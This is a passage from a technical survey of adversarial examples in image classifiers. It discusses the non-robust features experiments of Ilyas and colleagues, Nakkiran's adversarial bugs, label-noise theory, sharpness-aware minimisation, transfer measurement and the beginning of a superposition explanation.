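In a second model from Ilyas and colleagues, the weakness comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Two classes have normal distributions with means $\pm\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and the best classifier weights the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose input A has mean $\pm 1$ and variance 1, while input B has mean $\pm 0.1$ and variance 0.01. They predict the label equally well, but A gets a weight of 1 and B a weight of 10. A shift of 0.2 is enough to move B from one class's mean to the other's, but it barely affects A. The shift counts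 the same toward the attacker's limit for either input, even though it is twice B's standard deviation.

Adversarial training in this model replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and a smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a larger budget. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights become about 0.84 for A and 0.73 for B. The classifier still uses B, but much less.

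### Removing the brittle patterns

If networks are fragile because they learn brittle patterns, then removing those patterns from the training images should make a network more robust without adversarial training. Nobody can list the patterns in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of its second-to-last layer, which contain everything its final classifier uses. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they

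1. picked another training image at random as a starting point;
2. changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to make $\lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$ as small as possible, where $x_r$ is the changed image;
3. stored $x_r$ with the label $y$.

The finished image matches $x$ in whatever the robust network responds to. Everything else in it comes from the random starting image, so it has no systematic link with $y$. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. To people, the control images mostly still look like their starting images, so their labels seem wrong.

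They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on real CIFAR-10 photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two columns for attacked images are not directly comparable, because the 2019 attacks could move an image by up to 0.25 in straight-line distance, while the 2026 attacks could change each pixel value by up to 3/255.

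| Training | Clean, 2019 | Attacked, 2019 | Clean, 2026 | Attacked, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on photographs | 95.3 | 4.5 | 94.1 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial training on photographs | 90.8 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| Ordinary training on the robust set | 85.4 | 48.2 | 84.5 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary training on the control set | 87.7 | 0.8 | 81.5 | 3.4 |

The new network trained on the robust set was substantially robust, even though it was trained without any attacks. The control shows that the rewriting procedure alone doesn't have this effect. Ilyas and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, and accuracy levelled off at about 48 per cent.

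The gain shrinks quickly with larger budgets, to 21.9 per cent at 0.5 in the original and 2.0 per cent at 8/255 in the replication. Researchers disagree about why the robust set falls so far short of adversarial training. The experiment still shows that neither the architecture nor the training procedure is enough to make a network fragile regardless of the data. As Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses*, the more robust network had the same kind of architecture and training procedure as the fragile one.

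### Learning from images that look mislabelled

A second pair of datasets keeps the brittle patterns but makes the visible content useless or misleading for predicting the label. Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of class $y$, chose a target class $t$, and ran PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50 until it classified the image as $t$. They stored the perturbed image with the label $t$. For CIFAR-10, they limited the perturbation to a straight-line distance of 0.5, which is about 2.3 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values. A person would still see the original object and think the label was wrong.

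In the random-label set, $t$ is chosen uniformly at random from all the classes. In the fixed-label set, $t$ is always the class after the original one on the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". A new network trains only on these images and is then tested on unmodified photographs with their correct labels. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

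| Training set | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 replication | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 95.3 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Random labels | 63.3 | 62.0 | 87.9 |
| Fixed labels | 43.7 | 33.4 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 11 per cent on Restricted ImageNet. A network trained only on mislabelled images, such as cats labelled as deer, still learned to recognise real deer far more often than chance.

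Engstrom and colleagues explain that if attacks exploit only accidents of the first network, a second network trained on the attacked images should do no better than guessing on real photographs. Suppose the first network gave a large weight to some quantity that doesn't help predict the label in natural images. An attacker could flip its answers by slightly changing that quantity, and the second network would learn to rely on it too. Since the second network does much better than guessing on real photographs, at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

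Eric Wallace objected that the second network might just be copying the first, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying weights. It could still be copying the first network's features, but that is what they think happens, and it works only if those features are useful on real photographs.

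### Why fixed labels are the stronger test

A network trained on the random-label set could learn from a robust feature instead of from the weak clues. In the 101-number example, the attack adds $0.4t$ to every number, including the first, which is the robust feature. Because the new label $t$ has nothing to do with the original label $y$, the first number then averages $0.4t$, which makes it a clue to $t$.

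With fixed labels and two classes, $t = -y$. The weak clues start at an average of $-0.2t$, and the attack moves them to $0.2t$, their average in real data of class $t$. The first number starts at an average of $-0.9t$ and reaches only $-0.5t$, so it still points to the original class $y$. A network that relied on the first number would learn the rule backwards and get 5 per cent of real inputs right, while one that relied on the weak clues would get 97.7 per cent. Good accuracy on real data must therefore come from the brittle features.

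In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much the loophole matters by training a linear model on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, whose robustness can be checked exactly. Trained on the random-label set, the model reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on real test images, so robust features can explain at least that much of the 63.3 per cent, including the 10 points expected from guessing. (Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but that is the result for Restricted ImageNet.) The true share could be larger, because a linear model finds only the simplest leakage. With the fixed-label set, the same method gave 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

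In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept the point about the random-label set and say it was a main reason for making the fixed-label set. Ilyas and colleagues had also tested which signal a network relies on when the two conflict. They scored networks trained on the fixed-label images against both the correct labels and the shifted ones, under which a real cat counts as a "deer".

| Network used to make the perturbations | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
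|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8 | 65.5 |

The new network mostly relied on the brittle patterns when the perturbations came from an ordinary network, even though the visible object always predicted the training label. When the perturbations came from a robust network, it instead learned to match the visible objects to the incorrect training labels.

The fixed-label set also deals with a flaw in the definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, noticed that a feature can qualify as useful and non-robust without containing any brittle pattern that predicts the label. For a linear feature $f(x) = a^{\top}x / \lVert a \rVert_{\Sigma}$, the correlation under attack splits into two terms:

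$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_*}{\lVert a \rVert_{\Sigma}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary correlation, and the second grows with how easily an attacker can move the feature ($\lVert a \rVert_*$ measures the largest change per unit of budget). Both terms can be large when a feature combines many weak clues, as in the 100-clue average, or when it mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture predicts the label because of the robust feature, and an attacker can reverse it by changing the fragile one.

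If networks relied only on such mixtures, the attack would flip the useless ingredient, and the useful one would still match the original class. Networks trained on the fixed-label set would then fail on real photographs, but they don't. The experiment therefore distinguishes two cases that the definition treats as the same. Goh says that finding a definition that separates them is an open problem.

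The size of the fixed-label result is less certain than its direction. The replication's 33.4 per cent is ten points below the original, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports only 21.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a similar set. All three figures are clearly above 10 per cent, but they don't give a stable estimate of how much brittle patterns could contribute to a network's accuracy.

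### Transfer between networks

To test whether shared brittle patterns explain transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also the ones whose normally trained versions were fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, and some other property could make a network both a better learner and easier to fool. Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed not to transfer, also fit this trend, since new networks learn almost nothing from them.

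Engstrom and colleagues conclude from this only that adversarial examples *can* come from useful patterns. Fixing accidental flaws therefore won't remove them all, though some may still come from such flaws. They also don't blame only the data, because a pattern in the data makes a network vulnerable only if the network learns it.

Springer and colleagues found that ordinary networks have less in common than this account might suggest. They used the filtering procedure to make test images that preserve only what one network responds to. A second, ordinary network classified 58.3 per cent of the images correctly when the first network was also ordinary, and 79.9 per cent when the first was slightly robust. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class also transferred much better from slightly robust networks than from ordinary ones. Networks thus seem to share moderately robust patterns more than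 the most brittle ones.

### Are brittle patterns separate from what people see?

Springer and colleagues proposed that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to hidden signals unrelated to the visible object. Such a piece would be a good clue to "dog" or "cat" but easy to fake with a small perturbation.

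To test this, they took networks trained on the two mislabelled sets, which should have learned mainly brittle features, and showed them test images filtered through a robust network. If brittle and robust features were unrelated, the random-label network should do no better than guessing, and the fixed-label network should do worse, since any robust features it had learned would point to the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the random-label network scored 21 to 23 per cent and the fixed-label network 11 to 14 per cent, depending on how robust the filter was. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the random-label network scored 24 to 31 per cent and the fixed-label network 22 to 24 per cent.

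The CIFAR-10 margins are small for the fixed-label network, though the ImageNet results are clearer. The filter is a larger concern. Crawford and colleagues argue that datasets made this way still contain non-robust features. If they are right, the networks may have relied on features that the filter failed to remove. The experiment suggests that the two kinds of feature overlap, but it cannot identify a nose or a whisker as the source.

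### Do brittle patterns help other kinds of learning?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that all this evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled images. They argue that a truly useful feature should also serve networks that learn without labels, and they tested three such methods:

- In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image.
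- In masked image modelling, it fills in missing parts of an image.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images.

The researchers trained each kind of network separately on a robust and a non-robust dataset, both made with Ilyas and colleagues' filtering procedure, using a supervised network as the filter. They then tested how well a linear classifier on top of each network could classify real test images. To compare methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved after training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 79 per cent of its normal accuracy with the robust set but only 43 per cent with the non-robust set. Across all four methods, including supervised learning, the lowest figures were 79 per cent with the robust set and 31 per cent with the non-robust set.

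Li and colleagues also tested the reverse, making non-robust sets with each of the unsupervised methods and training all four kinds of network on them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the sets they built from random noise.

| Method used to make the set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
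| Diffusion | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

Each set worked best for the method that produced it, though contrastive learning did almost as well as masked modelling on the masked-modelling set. Similarly, attacks transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training images so that a network links it to a class. The comparison goes too far, because a planted mark doesn't help a network classify ordinary photographs, which is what the networks trained on mislabelled images were tested on. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it correlates with the label, and Li and colleagues' results don't refute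 that correlation.

A faint pattern may also predict the label well but be of little use to a method that never sees labels. Contrastive learning picks up features that distinguish one image from another, and the most prominent content in a non-robust image comes from the random starting picture. We would therefore expect some of the poor performance on this test even if the patterns really do predict the label.

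The findings limit the explanation of transfer, because attacks should cross between learning methods more easily if brittle patterns were simply there in the data for every network to learn. But part of the barrier comes from how Li and colleagues designed the attack. Their standard attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent. A simpler version, which pushed the network's activations away from those of the clean image, lowered it to 33.2 per cent, and a direct attack on classification lowered it to 0.8 per cent. The learning method seems to influence which patterns a network learns, but the boundary between methods is not sharp.

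They also found that networks trained on the robust sets were less robust than Ilyas and colleagues had reported. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, a supervised network trained on one such set kept 14.4 per cent accuracy under PGD and 12.4 per cent under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. With contrastive learning, accuracy on a robust set fell to 0.23 per cent.

### From patterns in the data to units in the network

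The mislabelled images show that standard attacks add patterns that help classify real photographs. They don't identify the patterns or the units that respond to them. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of the second-to-last layer as the network's features when they build their filtered sets, and Springer and colleagues define a feature as a single unit in that layer. But both groups measure the accuracy of whole networks, without patching or ablating any unit.

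Many different internal arrangements would give the same results. One network could add up the 100 weak clues in a single unit, and another could spread them over fifty units. The same attack would fool both, and both would learn equally well from the mislabelled data. Restoring one unit to its clean value would repair the first network and hardly affect the second.

A theoretical result makes the gap wider. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one very wide hidden layer and two classes. They proved that the perturbation $r_n$ of an image $x_n$ points, up to a small remainder, in the direction

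$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\, \Phi(x_n, x_k)\, x_k,$$

for the simplest loss function. Here $N$ is the number of training images, and $\Phi(x_n,x_k)$ is a positive number that depends on how far the same hidden units respond to both images. The sum adds the images of one class and subtracts those of the other, so what looks like noise is a faint blend of the whole training set. A second network trained on such perturbations gives the same answers as one trained on clean images, provided that the inputs are far enough from the boundary between the classes and a few other conditions hold. This is true even if it sees the perturbations alone, without the photographs underneath.

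The proof assumes that the hidden weights barely change during training, so the hidden units stay close to their random starting state and none has to become a detector for anything. A network can therefore learn from mislabelled images without specialised units, and the experiment's success in a ResNet-50 is not evidence that such units exist there. The superposition account offers another interpretation, in which the way the first network packs its features into shared dimensions affects what the perturbation carries.

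To test this directly, researchers could take a network trained only on fixed-label images and use patching to find the units responsible for its correct answers on real photographs. They could then look for units in an ordinary network that respond to the same images, and check whether restoring those units to their values on the clean image undoes an attack.

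## Are some adversarial examples only accidents of one trained model?

New networks can learn real classes from mislabelled PGD images, so PGD must add patterns that predict the label. But PGD finds only some of the perturbations within a given size limit. Others might fool a network without adding such patterns. Nakkiran (2019) found a way to construct them in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*.

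### Fooling one network but not its siblings

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog "plane". Planes usually appear against blue sky, so following the gradient toward "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, and blue is a real clue to the class. Nakkiran wanted to discard such clues and keep only what is peculiar to the attacked network. To do this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same kind (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, then searched within the budget for the image $x'$ that minimises

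$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $f$ is the attacked network, $f_i$ are the ten others, $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The first term is small when the attacked network answers "plane", and the second when the others still answer "dog". Making the picture bluer lowers the first term but raises the second, so the search has little reason to do it.

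Nakkiran then tried the attack on a new ResNet-18 that had not been used in the search. He also repeated the fixed-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which every perturbed image is labelled as the next class on the list. The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns show how a network trained on the perturbed images scored on real photographs.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
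|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, straight-line distance 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the network they were made to attack, but almost never fool a new one. A network trained on the perturbed images learns what a person would learn from them. For example, it learns to call a real cat a "deer" because the cats in its training images were labelled "deer".

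However, the second term also rewards strengthening clues to the true class, so it may do more than remove clues to the target. In a fixed-label set, clues to the true class point to the wrong answer, so they could lower the new network's accuracy even if some target clues remained. Random labels avoid this problem because the original class then has no link with the new label. Crawford and colleagues also ran that version, and their new network reached 11.3 per cent accuracy on real photographs, compared with 62.0 per cent with ordinary PGD images and 10 per cent for guessing. The perturbations therefore seem to contain almost nothing that predicts the target class.

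This is good evidence that adversarial bugs exist, and that at a standard budget an attacker can find one for nearly every image. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary attacks use them, because Nakkiran had to change the attack to get them.

### Vulnerability without a fragile pattern

Nakkiran also designed a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all white (every pixel +1) or all black (every pixel −1), plus random noise of at most 0.1 per pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell white from black even if an attacker shifts every pixel by almost 0.9.

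Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9 per cent of the training labels. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The difference comes from the wrong labels on about 1,000 of the squares. A mislabelled white square differs from a correctly labelled one only in its pixel noise, so to fit both, the network has to change its output sharply over tiny distances. An attacker can exploit those changes anywhere nearby. The pixel noise is necessary too, because without it the mislabelled squares would be identical to correctly labelled ones and the network couldn't fit them.

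Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a general version. Suppose the data fall into $k$ equally common clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class, and a fraction $\eta$ of the training labels is flipped at random. If the number of training examples is at least

$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every cluster contains a mislabelled example. Any two points in a cluster lie within $2\rho$ of each other, so an attacker with that budget can move any input onto a mislabelled example, where a classifier that fits the training data perfectly gives the wrong answer. With 100 clusters, 1 per cent wrong labels and $\delta = 0.05$, about 76,000 examples are enough. The type of classifier doesn't matter.

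Their experiments agree with the proof. In a task built from one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 with added noise, the network's activations for attacked 0s lay close to its activations for training 0s mislabelled as 1. They also gave random labels to 15 per cent of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all the random labels, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. Those 994 were only about a ninth of the randomised images, so adversarial training reduced memorisation without preventing it.

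Much of this may not carry over to photographs. Two pictures of cats usually differ by far more than 8/255 per pixel value, so the clusters in the proof would have to be very small and very numerous. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they concede that removing them doesn't make a network robust and that memorised errors alone don't explain how vulnerable real classifiers are. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) adds that people's actual labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones.

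### Why both sides can be right

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's results. They say they never meant to claim that "adversarial examples cannot be bugs", and they call the squares a neat demonstration of what theorists had already proved possible. They claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, which is compatible with others being bugs. They also think Nakkiran's experiment strengthens their explanation of transfer, because once the perturbations no longer transferred, new networks stopped learning from them.

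Another part of the reply is weaker. Nakkiran had suggested that PGD perturbations are partly random but that some of a real pattern "leaks" in. Engstrom and colleagues answered that if only a little leaked in, a network trained on the fixed-label set would still rely mainly on the visible object, but theirs relied mainly on the brittle patterns. In Nakkiran's replication with a budget of 8/255, however, the network relied more on the visible object, by 40.4 per cent to 23.7. With the straight-line budget, it relied slightly more on the brittle patterns. How strongly a network learns these patterns from PGD images therefore depends on the attack.

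Engstrom and colleagues also mention the high dimension of images as a possible source of bugs. Seven years later, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still leaves open whether adversarial examples come mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks.

### How many ordinary attacks are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how far each attack changes predictive patterns. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their class probabilities into one output, $\tilde f$. An attack on the original network then gets the score

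$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the ensemble's outputs on the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. The denominator is the average distance between its outputs for a clean image of the true class $y$ and a clean image of the target class $t$. Suppose a perturbation causes a cat to be classified as a dog. If the score is near 1, the ensemble's output changes about as much as it would if the cat photograph were replaced with one of a dog. If the score is near 0, the ensemble's output barely changes, and Crawford and colleagues count the example as a bug.

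They attacked ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD and scored only the successful attacks. In the table, "bugs" is the percentage of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, and "accuracy" is the percentage of images the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Budget | Ordinary network: accuracy | Bugs | Adversarially trained: accuracy | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
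| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 | 83.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 78.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 61.6 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Against an ordinary network, then, most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, and almost none are at 8/255. The cut-off of 0.10 is strict. Suppose there are only two classes and the ensemble is typically 95 per cent sure of a clean image. An attack that lowers the ensemble's confidence in the true class from 90 to 80 per cent scores about 0.14, so it doesn't count as a bug. Many of the attacks above the cut-off may therefore be mixtures, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

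Bugs make up a smaller share of successful attacks as the perturbation grows, but they fool the model on more images. At 1/255, only about a third of attacks succeed, so bugs fool the model on roughly a fifth of all test images. At 3/255, nearly every attack succeeds, and bugs fool the model on more than a third of them.

Nakkiran found a bug for almost every image at 8/255, so the 0.2 per cent doesn't mean that bugs disappear at that budget. PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class after the label flips, and with a large enough budget it adds predictive patterns as well. The score describes the finished perturbation, which may contain more than was needed to cause the error. An attack that could have succeeded with a bug at 1/255 may therefore count as an attack on predictive patterns at 8/255. Coppola and Lee's channel experiments had a similar problem with attacks that push an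 image far past the point of error.

### Bugs break when the image moves

A second test, which doesn't use the ensemble to judge the result, is whether an attack survives changes to the image. During training, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive these changes. An attack that works through such patterns should survive the changes too.

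They made two sets of attacked images at 16/255, one with ordinary PGD and one with Nakkiran's method, and applied the same random changes to both. The PGD images still produced the target label 95.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran's did so only 3.9 per cent of the time, and the network returned to the correct label for 85.7 per cent of them.

Attack strength could explain part of this gap. Nakkiran's method has to meet conditions on several networks at once, so it may leave the image only just past the boundary, where any small change would undo the attack. Comparing attacks that make the network equally confident in the wrong label would show how much of the gap this explains. The result still fits the idea that a bug exploits a narrow flaw. In the examples that Crawford and colleagues plotted, the loss rose steeply around a bug and much more gently around an ordinary attacked image or a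 clean one.

### Removing bugs without making features more robust

If bugs depend on steep changes in the loss, a training method that smooths the loss might remove them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is one such method. Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to the image, while SAM looks for the worst small change $\epsilon$ to the network's weights $w$:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon, x, y)\Big].$$

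Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was designed to improve accuracy on clean data. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that it also helps against weak attacks. In one comparison, with perturbations limited to an L2 (straight-line) distance of 32/255, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4 to 25.4 per cent and clean accuracy from 76.0 to 78.7 per cent. Adversarial training reached 57.5 per cent under attack, but its clean accuracy was 64.2 per cent.

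Zhang and colleagues proposed that SAM teaches a network more robust features. They supported this with a model from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one robust feature and many weakly predictive features predict the label. For weak features with mean $\eta$, adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, and SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM raises it by less than 1 per cent. The two values of $\epsilon$ limit different things, so the comparison isn't exact, but the theory gives little reason to expect a jump from 3.4 to 25.4 per cent.

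In Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, SAM cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the share of bugs at 3/255 fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent.

They then measured how robust the predictive patterns were. They looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network when the attack took its gradients only from the ensemble, so that it couldn't exploit flaws specific to that network. On CIFAR-10, fooling either the ordinary or the SAM-trained network took an average change of 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255), while fooling the adversarially trained network took 0.051 (13/255). SAM thus seems to remove bugs without making the predictive patterns harder to flip.

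The fall in bugs is slightly less certain than it looks, because Crawford and colleagues compared each SAM-trained network with an ensemble also trained with SAM. If SAM makes networks more alike, attacks will transfer between them more often and get higher scores, even if no bugs have been removed. The rise in accuracy under attack shows that at least some of the gain is real.

The gain is also small. Once perturbations reached 5/255, SAM-trained and ordinary networks both had only 0.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) is compatible with this result, proving that a flat loss guarantees robustness locally but not globally.

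### Why robust images don't make a fully robust network

In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained normally on a robust dataset, made with the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues, was 2.0 per cent accurate under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues had concluded from a similar gap that vulnerability comes from both the model and the data. Bugs also seemed likely to explain this gap, since the filtered images might teach robust features but give no protection against bugs.

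Crawford and colleagues tested this and found that bugs made up only 9.6 per cent of successful attacks on the new network at 8/255. Most of the attacks also changed the ensemble's answer, so the new network and its siblings had apparently learned brittle patterns again. To check, they used the new network as a filter and made a second set of images, which looked much more like those made with an ordinary network than those made with the adversarially trained one.

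Their explanation is that a robust feature can contain many brittle ones. Springer and colleagues had argued that the two kinds overlap. The robust network may recognise a dog by its overall shape, but the same image may also include fine texture that goes with dogs, and a normally trained network can learn to use that texture. Adversarial training prevents this by attacking the network throughout training, which a fixed set of images can't do.

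This explanation fits the scores at 8/255, but the evidence for the second set of images is only a visual comparison. At a budget of 3/255, bugs made up 40.3 per cent of successful attacks on the new network. Bugs therefore explain a good part of its failures at small budgets, but few of the failures behind the 2.0 per cent. Li and colleagues found that the robustness of such networks varies a lot with the random flips and crops used in training, so the exact size of the gap depends on the setup.

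### Does transfer measure the use of predictive patterns?

All these scores depend on the assumption that networks with different random starting weights learn nearly the same predictive patterns. If they do, an attack that changes such a pattern should also affect the ensemble.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found some support for this with an attack that uses no network. The attack shifts each image of a handwritten 3 or 7 toward the average image of the other digit, a direction that predicts the label by construction. It reduced accuracy from 98.2 to 39 per cent in a linear model, from 99.3 to 43 per cent in a fully connected network and from 99.9 to 76 per cent in a convolutional one. Different models therefore responded to the same predictive pattern, though not equally.

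Tramèr and colleagues give a counterexample in the same paper. They changed the two centre pixels so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels then identifies the digit perfectly, and a quadratic model can use that product but a linear model can't. Both models remained easy to fool, but adversarial examples for one didn't fool the other. The attack on the quadratic model exploits a perfect predictor, yet an ensemble of linear models would give the attack a score near zero.

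Crawford and colleagues reduce this risk by using the same architecture throughout, but even near-identical networks differ. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found that when an attack on one network also fooled a second, the second usually gave the same wrong answer. But on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, about 20 per cent of one-step targeted attacks led to a different wrong answer, even when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. Waseda and colleagues think both networks respond to the same brittle patterns but rely on them to different degrees. The score would still register these cases, because the ensemble's answer changes, but it would miss a case in which the other networks relied so little on the altered pattern that their answers stayed the same.

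In the example of the hundred weak clues, suppose one network uses only the first fifty and the others use only the last fifty. Each would be about 92 per cent accurate. An attack on the first network would flip fifty real clues without affecting the others. The attack would score as a bug, but a new network trained on such images with random labels would learn the fifty flipped clues and classify real data well. A network trained this way on Nakkiran's perturbations reached only 11.3 per cent accuracy, so they are better established as bugs than the low-scoring PGD attacks at 1/255, which nobody has put through this test separately.

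The score can also be too high. Crawford and colleagues trained every member of the ensemble on the same images, so all of them may have memorised the same wrong labels. An attack that moves an image toward a mislabelled one would fool the whole ensemble and seem to exploit a predictive pattern, when it actually exploits errors the models share. Shared errors of this kind can't explain all transfer, because Szegedy and colleagues saw attacks carry over between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Training each member of the ensemble on separate data would likewise keep memorised labels from raising the score.

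## Does packing many features into few dimensions create the weakness?

The third account traces the weakness to how a network stores what it learns, rather than to the patterns in the data or memorised errors it has learned. If a network has learned more features than a layer has dimensions, the features' directions must overlap. An attacker can then change the reading of one feature by changing unrelated features that overlap with it.

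### How overlapping directions interfere

Stevinson and colleagues define superposition as a layer holding more features than it has dimensions, while a decoder can still approximately recover each feature's activation. If no decoder could do this, the network would have lost some of the features.

Suppose each direction $v_i$ has length 1 and the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Later layers read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

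$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^{\top} v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true activation. The second is the interference, which would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove most of it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this protection fails if someone chooses the activations to make the sum large. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An ordinary input that fully activates two of them adds 0.2, and a bias of −0.3 cancels that. An attacker who raises all 100 by only 0.05 adds

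$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5,$$

which is more than the bias can cancel. The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over pixels, but here the small contributions come from unrelated features. Gorton and Lewis argue that the false activations then enter the next layer as inputs, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

### The best attack on a packed layer

To see exactly which inputs an attacker should change, Stevinson and colleagues use an artificial task. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network squeezes the input $x$ into a few dimensions and computes the class scores $z$ from there:

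$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h.$$

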